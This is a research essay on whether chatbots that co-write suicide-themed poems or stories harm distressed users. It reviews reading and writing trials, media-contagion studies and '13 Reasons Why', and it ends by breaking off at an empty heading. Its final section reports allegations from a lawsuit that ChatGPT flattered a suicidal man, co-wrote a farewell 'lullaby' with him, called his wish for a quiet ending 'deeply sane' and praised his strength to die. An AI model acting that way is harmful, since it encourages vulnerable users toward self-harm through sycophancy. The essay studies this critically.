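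The memoir was designed to be safe. About half of it concerns recovery, while most such books spend nearly all their pages on the illness, and much of it is dialogue in which a second voice answers any argument for the illness. We can therefore infer little from the result about books that lack that second voice. The trial could also have missed a fair amount of harm. With about thirty people left in each group, from 181 who originally signed up, a simple comparison would miss an effect of half a standard deviation about half the time. Some of those who left may have done so because they felt worse.

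Readers in both groups answered questions about the text while they read, which may be why both improved. An earlier experiment by the same three researchers points in a similar direction. They gave people two young-adult sports novels, with or without a guide that drew attention to healthier interpretations. People who had the guide showed weaker gender stereotypes about the body. The other differences weren't statistically significant, but vulnerability to eating disorders tended to fall slightly with the guide and rise slightly without it. Perhaps discussing a text matters as much as the text itself. A chatbot can provide both the text and the discussion, and it could ask the adult why his speaker never looks back at the house.

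### Stories of people who came through

Researchers in Vienna tested hopeful stories about suicide on people who had recently been suicidal. Earlier trials of such stories had used members of the general public. Niederkrotenthaler and Till (2019), in *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation*, randomly assigned 266 adults who had thought about suicide or attempted it in the past year to read one of three short articles. In the first, a woman called Martina described coming close to an attempt, phoning a crisis line and working through the crisis with a counsellor. In the second, an expert gave similar information and told the same story about a patient. In the third, Martina was campaigning to rebuild a railway line beside a lake. All three included the crisis line's details.

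People who read Martina's own account of her crisis scored lower on suicide risk than the railway group, both immediately and a week later. The difference at one week was 0.18 standard deviations, which means the average reader had a lower risk score than about 57% of the railway group. The difference was somewhat larger among the 51 people who had recently attempted suicide. The researchers saw no sign that the articles increased risk in the short term.

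The researchers asked participants how important various reasons for staying alive were to them, such as still having many things left to do. They didn't measure suicide attempts. By the end of the week, 140 of the 266 participants had stopped responding. Those who dropped out had resembled the others at the start, but nobody knows how they felt after reading.

A second trial suggests that the effect of a story may depend on the reader's diagnosis. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) gave a similar story or the railway story to 172 patients, nearly all of them in hospital. They matched the main character's gender to the patient's so that patients would identify more strongly with the character. Among the 99 patients with depression or another mood disorder, suicidal thoughts were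 slightly lower a week later than in the comparison group. Among the 73 with other diagnoses, suicidal thoughts increased slightly after the story, though the researchers describe this increase as just short of statistical significance. Patients who read about the crisis were in a worse mood immediately afterwards, but not a week later. They were also briefly more willing to call a helpline.

The subgroups were small, and the increase may be due to chance. If it is real, even a story that suicide researchers wrote to help can make some patients slightly worse, and a chatbot usually doesn't know its user's diagnosis. The hospital trial also excluded anyone at imminent risk, so it included very ill people but probably not the ones a chatbot company worries about most.

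Martina's story and the homecoming poem both begin with someone who is exhausted and wants to leave, but the story ends with a phone call and the poem ends with the speaker at the door. Even if the story helps by 0.18 standard deviations, the poem may not do an equal amount of harm. It could have no effect, or it could do more harm than the story does good, because it would be about the reader himself and match what he already half believes.

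### Writing alone

In 1986, the psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleague Sandra Beall published the first study of what is now called expressive writing. In the standard procedure, participants write for 15 to 20 minutes on three consecutive days about an important personal subject, exploring their deepest thoughts and feelings without worrying about grammar. They don't need a therapist, and they get no reply to what they write. A comparison group usually writes about something trivial, such as their plans for the day.

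Smyth's 1998 meta-analysis, *Written emotional expression*, was the first to pool trials of expressive writing. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* reports that it covered 13 studies of healthy people and found medium-sized benefits for both psychological and physical health. The evidence became less clear as trials accumulated, and the same paper counts three meta-analyses in favour of expressive writing and three that found no effect.

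For depression, the most useful of these is *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018), which combined 39 randomized trials with physically healthy adults. It found no significant long-term effect, according to *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment*. The effects were larger when people wrote more often and on a more specific topic. Reinhold and colleagues advised against relying on brief, self-directed writing to treat depressive symptoms.

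Writing seems to help people more when they are struggling with a particular trauma. *Writing therapy for posttraumatic stress* pooled trials with 633 participants and found substantial short-term improvement in trauma symptoms and depression. But the trials compared these writers with people on a waiting list, which is an easier test than comparing them with other people who wrote.

Writing may help because it forces people to put events in order. Smyth et al. describe an analysis of earlier participants' essays, in which those whose health improved had used few words about causes and insight at first and many by the last day. They seemed to be building a story. *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* recounts an experiment by Lyubomirsky and colleagues in which some students wrote about their worst experience while others only thought about it for the same length of time. A month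 later, the writers were more satisfied with their lives and reported better health. Each group had only about twenty people, so the finding is fragile, but it fits the common experience that a worry tends to repeat itself in the mind and to move forward when written down.

### When the writer is suicidal

The trials with suicidal writers are mostly disappointing. In *Does Writing About Suicidal Thoughts and Feelings Reduce Them?*, Kovac and Range (2002) screened students for suicidality and had 121 of them write for 20 minutes on four days over two weeks. One group reinterpreted upsetting events, a second wrote and rewrote the events and their feelings about them, and a third wrote about innocuous topics. Six weeks later, 98 students remained, and the groups did not differ in suicidality or depression. Automatic negative thoughts decreased in all three groups over the two weeks of writing.

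The same researchers got better results with mourners. In *Writing Projects*, Kovac and Range (2000) asked undergraduates who had lost someone to suicide to write about either the loss or something trivial. Those who wrote about the loss later felt less of the grief specific to suicide, but their general grief was no different. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a poem about a brother who killed himself may be more likely to benefit than someone who writes about wanting to die.

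More intensive treatment has not clearly done better at reducing suicidal thoughts. Kearns, Straud and colleagues (2025), in *Written Exposure Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms and Suicide Risk*, studied 95 suicidal patients with trauma symptoms at a military hospital. About half received their usual care, a plan for handling crises, and written exposure therapy, in which patients write about a trauma under a therapist's guidance. The rest received only usual care. The groups didn't differ in suicidal thoughts, though the patients who wrote reported milder trauma symptoms.

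Suicidal students and inpatients who wrote about painful things ended up, on average, no more suicidal than the comparison groups, so these results are not evidence of danger. The participants wrote in private or with a therapist, following instructions that researchers had written to help them, and nobody improved their sentences about wanting to die.

### Venting, reinterpreting and sticking to the facts

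Kovac and Range found no advantage in asking suicidal students to reinterpret events instead of simply writing them out. Hooley, Fox and colleagues (2018) found a larger difference in *Novel online daily diary interventions for nonsuicidal self-injury*. They recruited 144 adults, mostly young women, who had injured themselves at least twice in the past month, and had them write for five minutes a day for four weeks. One group wrote about something they had done that day that made them feel good about themselves. Another wrote about whatever was bothering them. A third recorded the day's events without any emotion, including what they ate, when they got to work and whom they phoned.

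People who kept the plain diary reported fewer days of suicidal thoughts than those who wrote about what bothered them, both at the end of the month and three months later. Hooley and colleagues had included the diary as a comparison and expected little from it. At three months, people who wrote about their good qualities also reported fewer such days than those who wrote about what bothered them. The groups did not differ significantly in self-injury, depression, suicide plans or suicidal behaviour.

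An unexpected result on one outcome among several could be chance, but the researchers point to a similar one in a trial by Celano and colleagues with high-risk patients who had just left hospital. In that trial, too, patients who recounted three events a day in neutral terms did better than patients who did positive psychology exercises, this time on hopelessness, depression and suicidality.

Participants enjoyed writing about their troubles more than writing about their good qualities, found it less annoying and completed more entries. Hooley and colleagues suggest that people who injure themselves may have such settled negative beliefs about themselves that praise, even their own, is unwelcome. A chatbot trained on what these participants liked would learn to offer them the exercise that helped least with their suicidal thoughts.

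All three groups improved over the month, including in how often they injured themselves. Some of the improvement probably came from people recovering from an unusually bad patch, which is when they are most likely to sign up for a study. The participants also knew that a member of the research team read their entries every day. Tests of an AI journaling app should therefore compare it with a plain diary that somebody reads, because users who improve with the app might also have improved with the diary.

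Besides venting or reinterpreting their emotions, people can write to accept them. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* reports better outcomes when the instructions encouraged acceptance, and when the writers were more engaged in the task. Acceptance would suit a poem well, because the speaker in the adult's poem can be desperately tired without concluding that she should die.

### Writing with a language model

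A person who writes with a language model may come to believe ideas that the model contributed. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged which opinions the posts expressed, and the writers completed a survey about social media.

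Writing with the assistant led people to express more of its slant in their posts, and it also shifted their own answers in the survey.

This study is the closest thing here to an experimental test of whether a co-writer can change what somebody believes. It makes the re-authoring hypothesis more plausible, though it's hard to say how much more. Most people don't have very firm views on whether social media is good for society, and they lose nothing by changing them. The wish to go on living is probably harder to change, because habits, other people and fear sustain it. The survey also came right after the writing task, so it can't show whether the shift lasted.

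The adult's case differs from Jakesch's experiment in two other ways. Jakesch's participants stated an opinion as themselves in a post, while the poem has a speaker who may not share the adult's views, which should weaken the effect. But the adult asked for the slant, which should strengthen it. Some of Jakesch's participants presumably resisted an opinion they hadn't requested. The adult has no reason to argue with a draft that follows his instructions and is more graceful than he could write himself.

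Current models are also far more capable than the assistant in that experiment. They can keep the dog's name consistent over twenty drafts and adjust the tone on request. Better writing may be more persuasive, but a chatbot could equally use its skill to keep a second voice in the poem. If chatbots do have the influence that makes the homecoming worrying, they also have some power to make staying alive sound plausible. Using that power without telling the user would raise a separate problem. Jakesch and colleagues argue that the opinions built into language technologies need more careful monitoring and engineering. That concern also applies to a hidden opinion in favour of life.

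### The experiment that is hard to run

The writing trials described here all tested something researchers hoped would help distressed participants. None asked participants to romanticize death or injury or had them write with a language model.

Researchers have been wary of much milder tasks than writing stories that romanticize self-harm. *Changes in Comorbid Conditions After Prolonged Exposure for PTSD* explains that trials of trauma therapy typically exclude acutely suicidal people because of concern that talking about the trauma will make them worse. That concern may be exaggerated. One trial with rape survivors excluded women who intended to kill themselves, but among those who took part, the share with any suicidal thoughts fell from about 24% to 10% during treatment.

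Some researchers now ask suicidal patients to write about suicide itself. *Written Exposure Therapy for Suicide Prevention (WET-SP)* (2025) sets out a trial with military patients in hospital after suicidal thoughts, plans or an attempt. Patients write about the same suicidal crisis for 30 minutes in each of five sessions with a therapist. The trial was to enrol 160 people and finish collecting its main data in June 2026, according to BiotechHunter's *Written Exposure Therapy for Suicide Prevention*, a copy of the trial's registration.

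Whatever the subject of the writing, an ethics committee can accept some risk if participants may benefit and a clinician is there to notice trouble. It is much harder to justify assigning people a task that researchers suspect is harmful in order to measure the harm. Troscianko could set a limit in advance and leave her memoir unpublished if readers got worse. With suicidal participants, crossing the limit might mean that someone had died.

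A more acceptable trial would start with people who have already asked for such a poem. A chatbot has to respond to them, and nobody knows whether it should ask a question first or offer a poem in which the speaker turns back. Researchers could assign those two responses at random, with consent and a clinician on call, without inviting anyone to romanticize self-harm. They would not learn how the requested poem affects people, but they might learn which response leaves people less hopeless the next day.

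To have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Martina's story made, a simple comparison would need nearly 500 people in each group to answer the final questionnaire. More than half of the participants in that trial dropped out within a week, and people who become suicidal after writing a poem may be the least likely to come back and report it.

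## Media studies: what happens after suicide stories reach the public

Media researchers count the suicides in a whole country before and after a story about suicide appears. They don't recruit participants, so they avoid the problem of dropouts, and they have enough deaths to study, which trials of reading and writing never have. But they learn almost nothing about individuals, and they usually can't find out whether anyone who died had seen the story.

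### From Goethe to the front page

In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero kills himself after the woman he loves rejects him. People said young men across Europe were copying his suicide, and several places banned the book. Nobody counted the deaths, so we don't know whether suicides increased.

In 1974 the American sociologist David Phillips studied 33 suicides that had made the front page of *The New York Times* between 1947 and 1968. He compared the number of suicides in the United States after each story with the number in the same months of neighbouring years. Suicides rose after 26 of the 33 stories, whereas chance alone would have produced a rise after about half. The rise was larger when a story got more publicity, and it occurred mainly where newspapers had carried the story. Phillips called this the Werther effect.

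Researchers now usually fit a statistical model to years of monthly or daily suicide counts. The model estimates the long-term trend, the seasonal pattern, and how strongly high months tend to follow other high months. Researchers use these estimates to calculate how many suicides to expect had the story never appeared, then divide the actual number by the expected number to get a rate ratio. If 200 suicides were expected and 226 occurred, the rate ratio is 1.13, meaning 13% more suicides than expected.

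Death certificates give the actual number of suicides, but the expected number has to be estimated, and most disputes in this field are about how to do that.

### Celebrities and fictional characters

Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, who ran the trials of Martina's story, also led the main reviews combining this research. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of news reports about real deaths. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of entertainment media.

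| What people saw | What researchers counted | Change | 95% confidence interval | Studies pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News of a celebrity's suicide | All suicides | +13% | +8% to +18% | 14 |
| News that gave the celebrity's method | Suicides by that method | +30% | +18% to +44% | 11 |
| One more news item about suicide of any kind | All suicides | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% | 5 |
| Fictional suicide | All suicides | +18% | +9% to +27% | 2 |
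| Fictional suicide or attempt | Suicide attempts | +33% | −16% to +109% | 2 |

The evidence that reports of celebrity suicides are followed by more suicides is fairly strong. Individual results varied a lot, and some studies that found nothing may never have been published, but the pattern is hard to explain as badly estimated trends. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found that suicides in South Korea rose by 16.4% within a day of the reports. It also found that people reacted more strongly when the celebrity was of their own gender, a difference that a faulty estimate of the national trend wouldn't produce.

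Fiction appears to have a larger effect than celebrity news, but the estimate of 18% is much less reliable. It comes from two studies of the same television series, "13 Reasons Why", both led by members of the review team. When the team added four weaker studies, the estimate didn't change, but the interval around it widened until it just reached no effect. The reviewers also saw signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

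Schmidtke and Häfner's study is one of the weaker ones, but it deserves more attention than its rating suggests. It examined *Death of a Student*, a 1981 West German series about a 19-year-old who kills himself. Suicides by the same method rose among men aged 15 to 29 after the broadcast, and rose again, by less, when the series was repeated the following year. Because the rise happened twice, it is harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

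All twelve studies in the fiction review were about television. Researchers have hardly studied novels, although the Werther effect is named after one, and they have studied poems even less.

### "13 Reasons Why"

Netflix released all thirteen episodes of "13 Reasons Why" on 31 March 2017. Hannah Baker, its 17-year-old main character, kills herself and leaves tapes for the people she holds responsible. The series showed her death in detail because its creators thought that seeing how painful it was would deter viewers from suicide. Netflix later removed the scene. The series also made asking for help look pointless and suggested that her death might do other people some good. Since millions of teenagers watched it within a few weeks, any effect of fiction on suicide should have been unusually easy to find.

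Two American studies published in 2019 seemed to find a rise in youth suicides after the series came out. In *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020, online 2019) looked at ages 10 to 17. The suicide rate in April 2017 was 29% higher than expected and the highest of any month in the five years they studied. They estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues used Twitter and Instagram posts to estimate when people were paying attention to the series, and chose April to June. They estimated 94 additional suicides at ages 10 to 19 in that period, a rise of 13%, and found no increase among older people.

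Researchers in Ontario reported 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in the nine months after the series was released, a rise of 18%, according to *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review of research on the series.

Daniel Romer, research director at a public policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted the first of these results. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), he used a different method to remove the long-term trend from the same monthly figures and found no convincing effect.

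| | Ages | Period | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues | 10–17 | April 2017 | +35% | +15%, not statistically significant |
| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues | 10–19 | April to June 2017 | +12% | +22% |
| Romer | 10–17 | April 2017 | A rise, but no larger than in March | A small rise, not statistically significant |

### Why the analyses disagree

The main dispute is about what would have happened in 2017 without the series. Youth suicide in the United States had been rising since 2008, and among young men aged 15 to 19 the rate rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. Romer points out that Bridge's forecast for 2017 was nearly flat. Using such a forecast means attributing every death above it to the series, including those expected from the existing upward trend.

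Bridge and colleagues had tried to guard against this kind of mistake by checking homicides, which did not change. That makes a general increase in violence an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a trend that affects only suicide, which was Romer's concern.

They also disagree about why boys' suicides were already high in March, when viewers could watch the series only on the last day of the month. In a later exchange, Bridge and colleagues said that Netflix had been showing trailers to young people throughout March. Romer answered that Google searches and crisis-line conversations about the series didn't pick up until April, according to Medical Xpress' *Controversy continues over '13 Reasons Why' and adolescent suicide* (2020). If the trailers explain the high number in March, they must have been about as dangerous as the thirteen-hour series itself, which seems unlikely.

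In 2022 Romer repeated the analysis with weekly figures. He found that adolescent suicides follow the school year and normally rise from March to April. After removing this pattern, he found no remaining effect of the series.

Bridge's results don't establish that boys and girls reacted differently, which weakens Romer's other objection, that a story about a girl should mostly have affected girls. Only about 36 girls in this age group died by suicide in an average month before the release, so a 15% rise would mean five or six more deaths. Ordinary variation could hide a rise of that size or create one. The confidence intervals for boys and girls overlap widely, and in Ontario the increase was almost the same for both sexes.

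Romer himself thinks the series probably did more harm than good to vulnerable girls. But he argues that monthly totals can't show this, partly because they reflect only the difference between harm and benefit. The total rises by two whether a story leads ten people to kill themselves and stops eight others from doing so, or leads two people to kill themselves and affects no one else.

### Viewers who finished and viewers who stopped

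Separating harm from benefit requires surveying viewers. In *Investigating harmful and helpful effects of watching season 2 of 13 Reasons Why*, Arendt, Scherr, Romer and colleagues surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 shortly before the season's 2018 release and again about a month after it. By the second survey, 214 had watched the whole season, 225 had watched some of it, and 290 had watched none.

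Viewers who stopped partway had a higher suicide risk and were less optimistic afterwards than those who finished, even after the researchers adjusted for how viewers had felt before watching. Students who finished were less likely to report recent suicidal thoughts or self-harm than students who hadn't watched. The last episode, in which Hannah's mother tells a grieving friend that staying alive is always better, may have helped.

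These results don't establish that watching part of the season was harmful or that watching all of it was helpful. People may have stopped watching because they were getting worse for some other reason, and those who could bear to finish may already have been recovering. The researchers hadn't predicted the benefit among students. When they compared more closely matched viewers and non-viewers, the difference in self-harm remained, but the difference in suicidal thoughts was no longer statistically significant.

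Survey results on the first season differ just as much, largely because the surveys sampled different people. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues summarize two. Among Facebook users who liked the series and had a history of suicidal thoughts, 59% said these thoughts had decreased after watching and 17% said they had increased. Among suicidal young people in an emergency department who had seen it, about half thought it had raised their risk, and those who identified with Hannah were especially likely to think so. Neither group is typical of viewers, since fans are the most likely to have enjoyed the series and the emergency patients were in crisis.

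Together, these studies are compatible with either a small rise in suicides after the first season or no rise. There is better evidence that the same series can help some viewers and harm others.

### The Papageno effect

Niederkrotenthaler and his colleagues sorted nearly 500 Austrian press reports about suicide from the first half of 2005 by content and looked at how suicide numbers changed afterwards. Repeated coverage of the same death was associated with more suicides, while suicides tended to fall slightly after articles about people who had thought about suicide and come through. In 2010, the researchers named this protective effect after Papageno in *The Magic Flute*, who despairs of ever seeing his beloved again and is about to kill himself when three child-spirits stop him and suggest something else he could do (*Hope and Hopelessness*).

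That was a correlation in one small country over six months. But researchers can test the Papageno effect, unlike the Werther effect, in randomized trials, because ethics committees don't object to giving people a hopeful story. They have run such trials with newspaper articles, documentaries, websites, films and videos, according to *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025).

For *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) obtained the original data from eight such trials. Their main analysis covered 569 people who were already vulnerable to suicide. Those given a recovery story had fewer suicidal thoughts than those given an unrelated story, by 0.22 standard deviations, which is close to the effect of Martina's story alone. The stories had no clear effect on whether people intended to seek help. No trial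 followed people for more than about four weeks.

Studies of the Werther effect count deaths, but researchers can't tell who saw the story. In the Papageno trials they do know, but they measure suicidal thoughts rather than deaths.

In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the telephone number of the national suicide prevention helpline. It begins with a caller telling a counsellor that he doesn't want to be alive, and ends with him wanting to live. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255"*, identified the 34 days on which the song got the most attention: three after its release, 28 after Logic performed it at the MTV Video Music Awards, and three after the Grammys. Over those days, the helpline received 6.9% more calls than expected, and there were 245 (5.5%) fewer suicides than expected.

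The increase in calls is convincing because people had to get the number from somewhere. The fall in suicides is less convincing because it was not statistically significant after any one of the three events, and it stopped being significant overall when the researchers added two smaller peaks of attention. Most of the 34 days also came from a single stretch in late August and September, which included National Suicide Prevention Week and followed the suicide of a famous singer. The researchers adjusted for both, but such adjustments are imperfect.

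In January 2022, the Belgian singer Stromae performed "L'enfer", a song about his own suicidal thoughts, live on the French evening news to more than seven million viewers. Many people called it a breakthrough for suicide prevention, but six days later, hospital admissions for suicide attempts rose among women aged 20 to 24, and calls to the French helpline didn't rise (*The impact of the live broadcast of Stromae’s song L’enfer*). The researchers found no such increase in admissions in the general population or in other young age groups, so the rise in this one group may be due to chance.

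If the difference between the songs is real, it is most likely because the caller in Logic's song gets an answer. Stromae's song describes despair honestly but, like many good poems about suicidal feelings, doesn't show listeners what to do next.

### Films in the laboratory

In an experiment published in 2010, Benedikt Till, a psychologist in Vienna, measured how 150 people who were not suicidal felt before and after watching full-length dramas about suicide. Some saw versions that left out the death. The viewers' mood worsened and they became tenser, but their satisfaction with life rose and their suicidality scores fell. Cutting the death made no clear difference.

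Perhaps the viewers left the film glad to have their own lives. A viewer in a situation like the character's has less reason to feel relieved.

Till's next experiment, in 2015, suggests as much. He and his colleagues randomly assigned 95 adults to watch a film in which the main character kills himself, one in which the main character overcomes a suicidal crisis, or one unrelated to suicide. After the first film, suicidality rose among viewers who had been above the median beforehand. Because the participants were members of the public, this group included many people with only slight suicidal tendencies.

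Because the study divided viewers among three films and then split them at the median, that finding rests on roughly sixteen people. It also covers only how they felt right after the film, not in the following week. Still, it comes from a randomized study, and it is consistent with the difference between healthy readers of anorexia memoirs and patients. It would not have shown up in an average across all viewers.

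### What the guidelines warn against

Under media guidelines, journalists should not glorify a person who died by suicide, attribute the death to a single cause, present suicide as a solution, or describe the method. They should also avoid repeating the story, and should say where to find help. "13 Reasons Why" broke most of these rules, so even if it raised the suicide rate, nobody could tell which breach was responsible.

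The rule against naming the method has the most evidence. Suicides by the method a celebrity used rise by 30% after reports that name it, more than twice the rise in suicides overall, so people evidently copy the method. This doesn't show how many of those who died would have lived if reporters had left the method out, since some might have died in another way.

The rule against glorifying suicide has some indirect support. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note that suicides don't increase when the famous person who dies is regarded as a villain, which suggests that admiration matters. But admired celebrities also get longer and warmer coverage, and no study has varied the warmth while keeping the person the same.

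The rules against presenting suicide as having a single cause, or as a solution, are plausible but have little evidence behind them. It makes sense that a reader in despair would be worse off for reading that one humiliation is reason enough to die, or that death brought somebody peace. Till's 2015 experiment fits this, but his films differed in many ways besides whether they showed suicide as a solution. The advice to include hope and sources of help has better support, from the recovery trials and from the calls to the helpline in Logic's song.

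The guidelines are sensible for newspapers because journalists lose very little by following them, even if some of the advice proves unnecessary. They are harder to apply to the homecoming poem. The poem names no method, so it already follows the best-supported rule. It breaks the rules against romanticizing death and presenting it as a solution, but the evidence for those rules is thin. AI companies that borrow from the guidelines may therefore adopt some rules with much weaker support than others.

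### A text with one reader

*Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, a study of the period around Robin Williams's death, lists three ways coverage might lead to suicides: people identify with the person who died, widespread reporting makes suicide seem a normal response to hardship, and details of the method bring that method to mind. The poem gives no details of a method. The effect of widespread reporting is mostly missing too, because the adult who asks for the poem doesn't see a whole country mourning its speaker. If the Werther effect depends on fame and publicity, it should be much weaker for a private poem.

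Identification works the other way, because a chatbot can make a character resemble one reader more closely than any broadcaster could. South Koreans reacted more strongly to the suicides of celebrities of their own gender. The speaker of the adult's poem shares his street, his dog and his tiredness, and he can give her any other features he wants.

The adult also differs from the audiences in these studies. News and television reach everyone, and most people are in no danger, so a population figure greatly understates the effect on the people a story does affect. Suppose a quarter of Americans aged 10 to 19 watched "13 Reasons Why", they were otherwise at the same risk as the rest, and the series affected only them. A 13% rise in the whole age group would then require a rise of about 53% among viewers, and a larger one among vulnerable viewers. Either fiction can be far more dangerous to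 a few people than the pooled figures suggest, or the 13% is too high. Someone who asks for a poem about his own death after two weeks of worrying messages is much more likely than the average viewer to be one of those few.

On the other hand, he brought the subject up, so he already has the idea, whereas a news report can put suicide into the mind of someone who wasn't thinking about it. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* reports that people who see suicide-related material in laboratory experiments have, on average, slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards, which is mildly reassuring. But most of these experiments used fairly mild material, and something more immersive might do harm, according to the same paper. Writing twenty drafts of a poem about oneself is probably more immersive than a questionnaire or a short text, though nobody has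 measured this.

Co-writing also makes it easy to change the ending. The rapper Logic needed a record label and an awards show to reach people with a story in which someone calls for help. A chatbot can offer the adult such a story in seconds, and the recovery trials give some reason to think this could help a little. But unlike the trial participants, who accepted the story they were given, the adult has asked for a different one and can reject any draft in which the speaker turns back.

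The students who seemed to benefit from the second season of "13 Reasons Why" had watched it through to an ending written in advance. An adult writing a poem with a chatbot has no such ending to reach and can stop at any point. If he stops after the second draft, he is left with however that draft ends.

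## Real conversations: court filings, chat logs and users' accounts

A lawsuit in California describes a real man who wrote something like the homecoming poem requested by the imaginary adult. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who lived in Colorado, died by suicide in the autumn of 2025. A few weeks earlier, he and ChatGPT had turned his favourite picture book into a farewell that included details of his own life. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 January 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1387*.

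Gray's lawyers chose which messages to quote in the complaint, and no jury has heard their account. The case is still better documented than most, because Futurism read the entire 289-page conversation in which the farewell appears (*ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o*, 2026).

### Seeker and Juniper

404 Media's *Tell Everyone* recounts that Gordon started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly to write silly stories and develop private jokes with his partner, Megan Jones. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it he loved it, to see how it would respond, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." OpenAI released GPT-4o that May, and users and the company soon found it excessively flattering. When Gordon told ChatGPT he loved it in 2025, it replied, "I love you too."

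The new model may explain the difference, but so may the conversations in between. Gray also blames a memory feature that carried details from one chat to the next, and by 2025 the chatbot had a lot of material about her son. By the end of 2024, he was calling it Juniper and it was calling him Seeker. He was seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist, and he was struggling with the end of a long relationship. In April 2025 he asked whether it now knew him better than anyone else on the planet, and it replied that it did and that it wasn't leaving.

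OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but brought it back within days after many users who were attached to it protested. Gordon greeted the restored model by name. It replied that it had felt the break too, and that the newer model hadn't loved him the way GPT-4o did.

On 28 August Gordon asked the chatbot about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents had just sued OpenAI over his suicide. The chatbot first dismissed the story as a rumour. When Gordon supplied evidence, it called the death a collapse of every safeguard. Gordon wrote that Raine's chats sounded like his own. The chatbot answered that the intimacy he was describing was exactly what could go wrong, then assured him that it was aware of the danger.

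When Gordon raised the subject himself, the model accurately described the risk he was in. That was stronger than the notices that Voinea and colleagues recommend, but he carried on, and the model's replies in October were no more careful. Its description of the danger had no visible effect on how it answered when he wasn't asking about it.

### A bedtime book about dying

On 8 October Gordon opened a new chat and asked for help understanding what the end of consciousness might be like. The chatbot described death as painless and neutral, a place to stop. He wrote that the conversation had begun as a joke and ended up changing him, and the chatbot replied that he was standing in "something sacred".

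The next day, Gordon and the chatbot rewrote Margaret Wise Brown's *Goodnight Moon*, in which a small rabbit says goodnight to the things in its room. Gordon's version said goodbye to the world and its hardships, and drew on his childhood and his troubles. Gray calls it a "suicide lullaby". For nearly three more weeks, he and the chatbot returned to the idea of death as quiet, often with a phrase about the house going quiet. The chatbot mentioned a crisis line once in the conversation. On 27 October he ordered a copy of the book, and a day later he ended the chat with words from it. The police found him dead on 2 November with the book beside him. He had left notes asking his family to read the conversation.

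The complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged Gordon to read his favorite book as a farewell and a first rehearsal for death, according to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*. After that, the title could have a private meaning for him, while a friend who saw it on his phone would have thought of bedtime.

The conversation also made death sound like rest, as the homecoming poem does. If a man writes that his family would be better off without him, a friend can tell him that this is false, but it is hard to argue with his wish for some quiet because a wish isn't a factual claim.

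The chatbot also praised Gordon. It wrote that preferring a quiet ending after a lifetime of noise was "deeply sane", which treats him as the author of an ending and compliments his taste. Gray alleges that it praised him, too, for having the strength to go through with suicide. The chatbot was the lullaby's only witness and, unlike the witnesses in narrative therapy, had helped to write what it was witnessing.

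Gray also alleges that her son told ChatGPT that he did not want to die. A narrative therapist would have treated this as a unique outcome and asked about it for as long as he would answer. It would help to know when he wrote it. If he wrote it before the lullaby, the rewriting may have worn down a wish to live, but if he wrote it afterwards, that wish had survived the rewriting, at least for a while.

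This is the closest thing to a real example of re-authoring in reverse, but the lullaby was only one of several possible influences on him. Gordon had spent months in what he experienced as a loving relationship with the chatbot. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, the complaint also quotes replies, outside any story, that presented death as something he could choose when he was ready. He had also lost a partner he still loved. More than three weeks passed between the lullaby and his death, so if the lullaby contributed, it was probably because he kept returning to it. He may also have been close to a decision already and used the book to express it.

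Accounts differ on who rewrote the book. Futurism writes that ChatGPT helped Gordon turn it into a farewell, while Courthouse News writes that the chatbot transformed it. If the idea was Gordon's, he resembles the adult in the example, who comes with a request. If the chatbot proposed it, a company could prevent another such text by training its models not to suggest one, without having to refuse any requests.

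### The state of the lawsuit

OpenAI called Gordon's death "a very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it had continued to train ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people towards help. The claims in Gray's lawsuit include wrongful death, encouragement of suicide and product defects. She wants damages and an order that would make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when anyone discusses suicide or self-harm.

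In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined her case with eleven others for joint management and paused them all until a new judge took over. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August the judge was still settling which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). A verdict on Gordon's conversations could be years away. The number of plaintiffs is growing, and eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

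### Three other deaths

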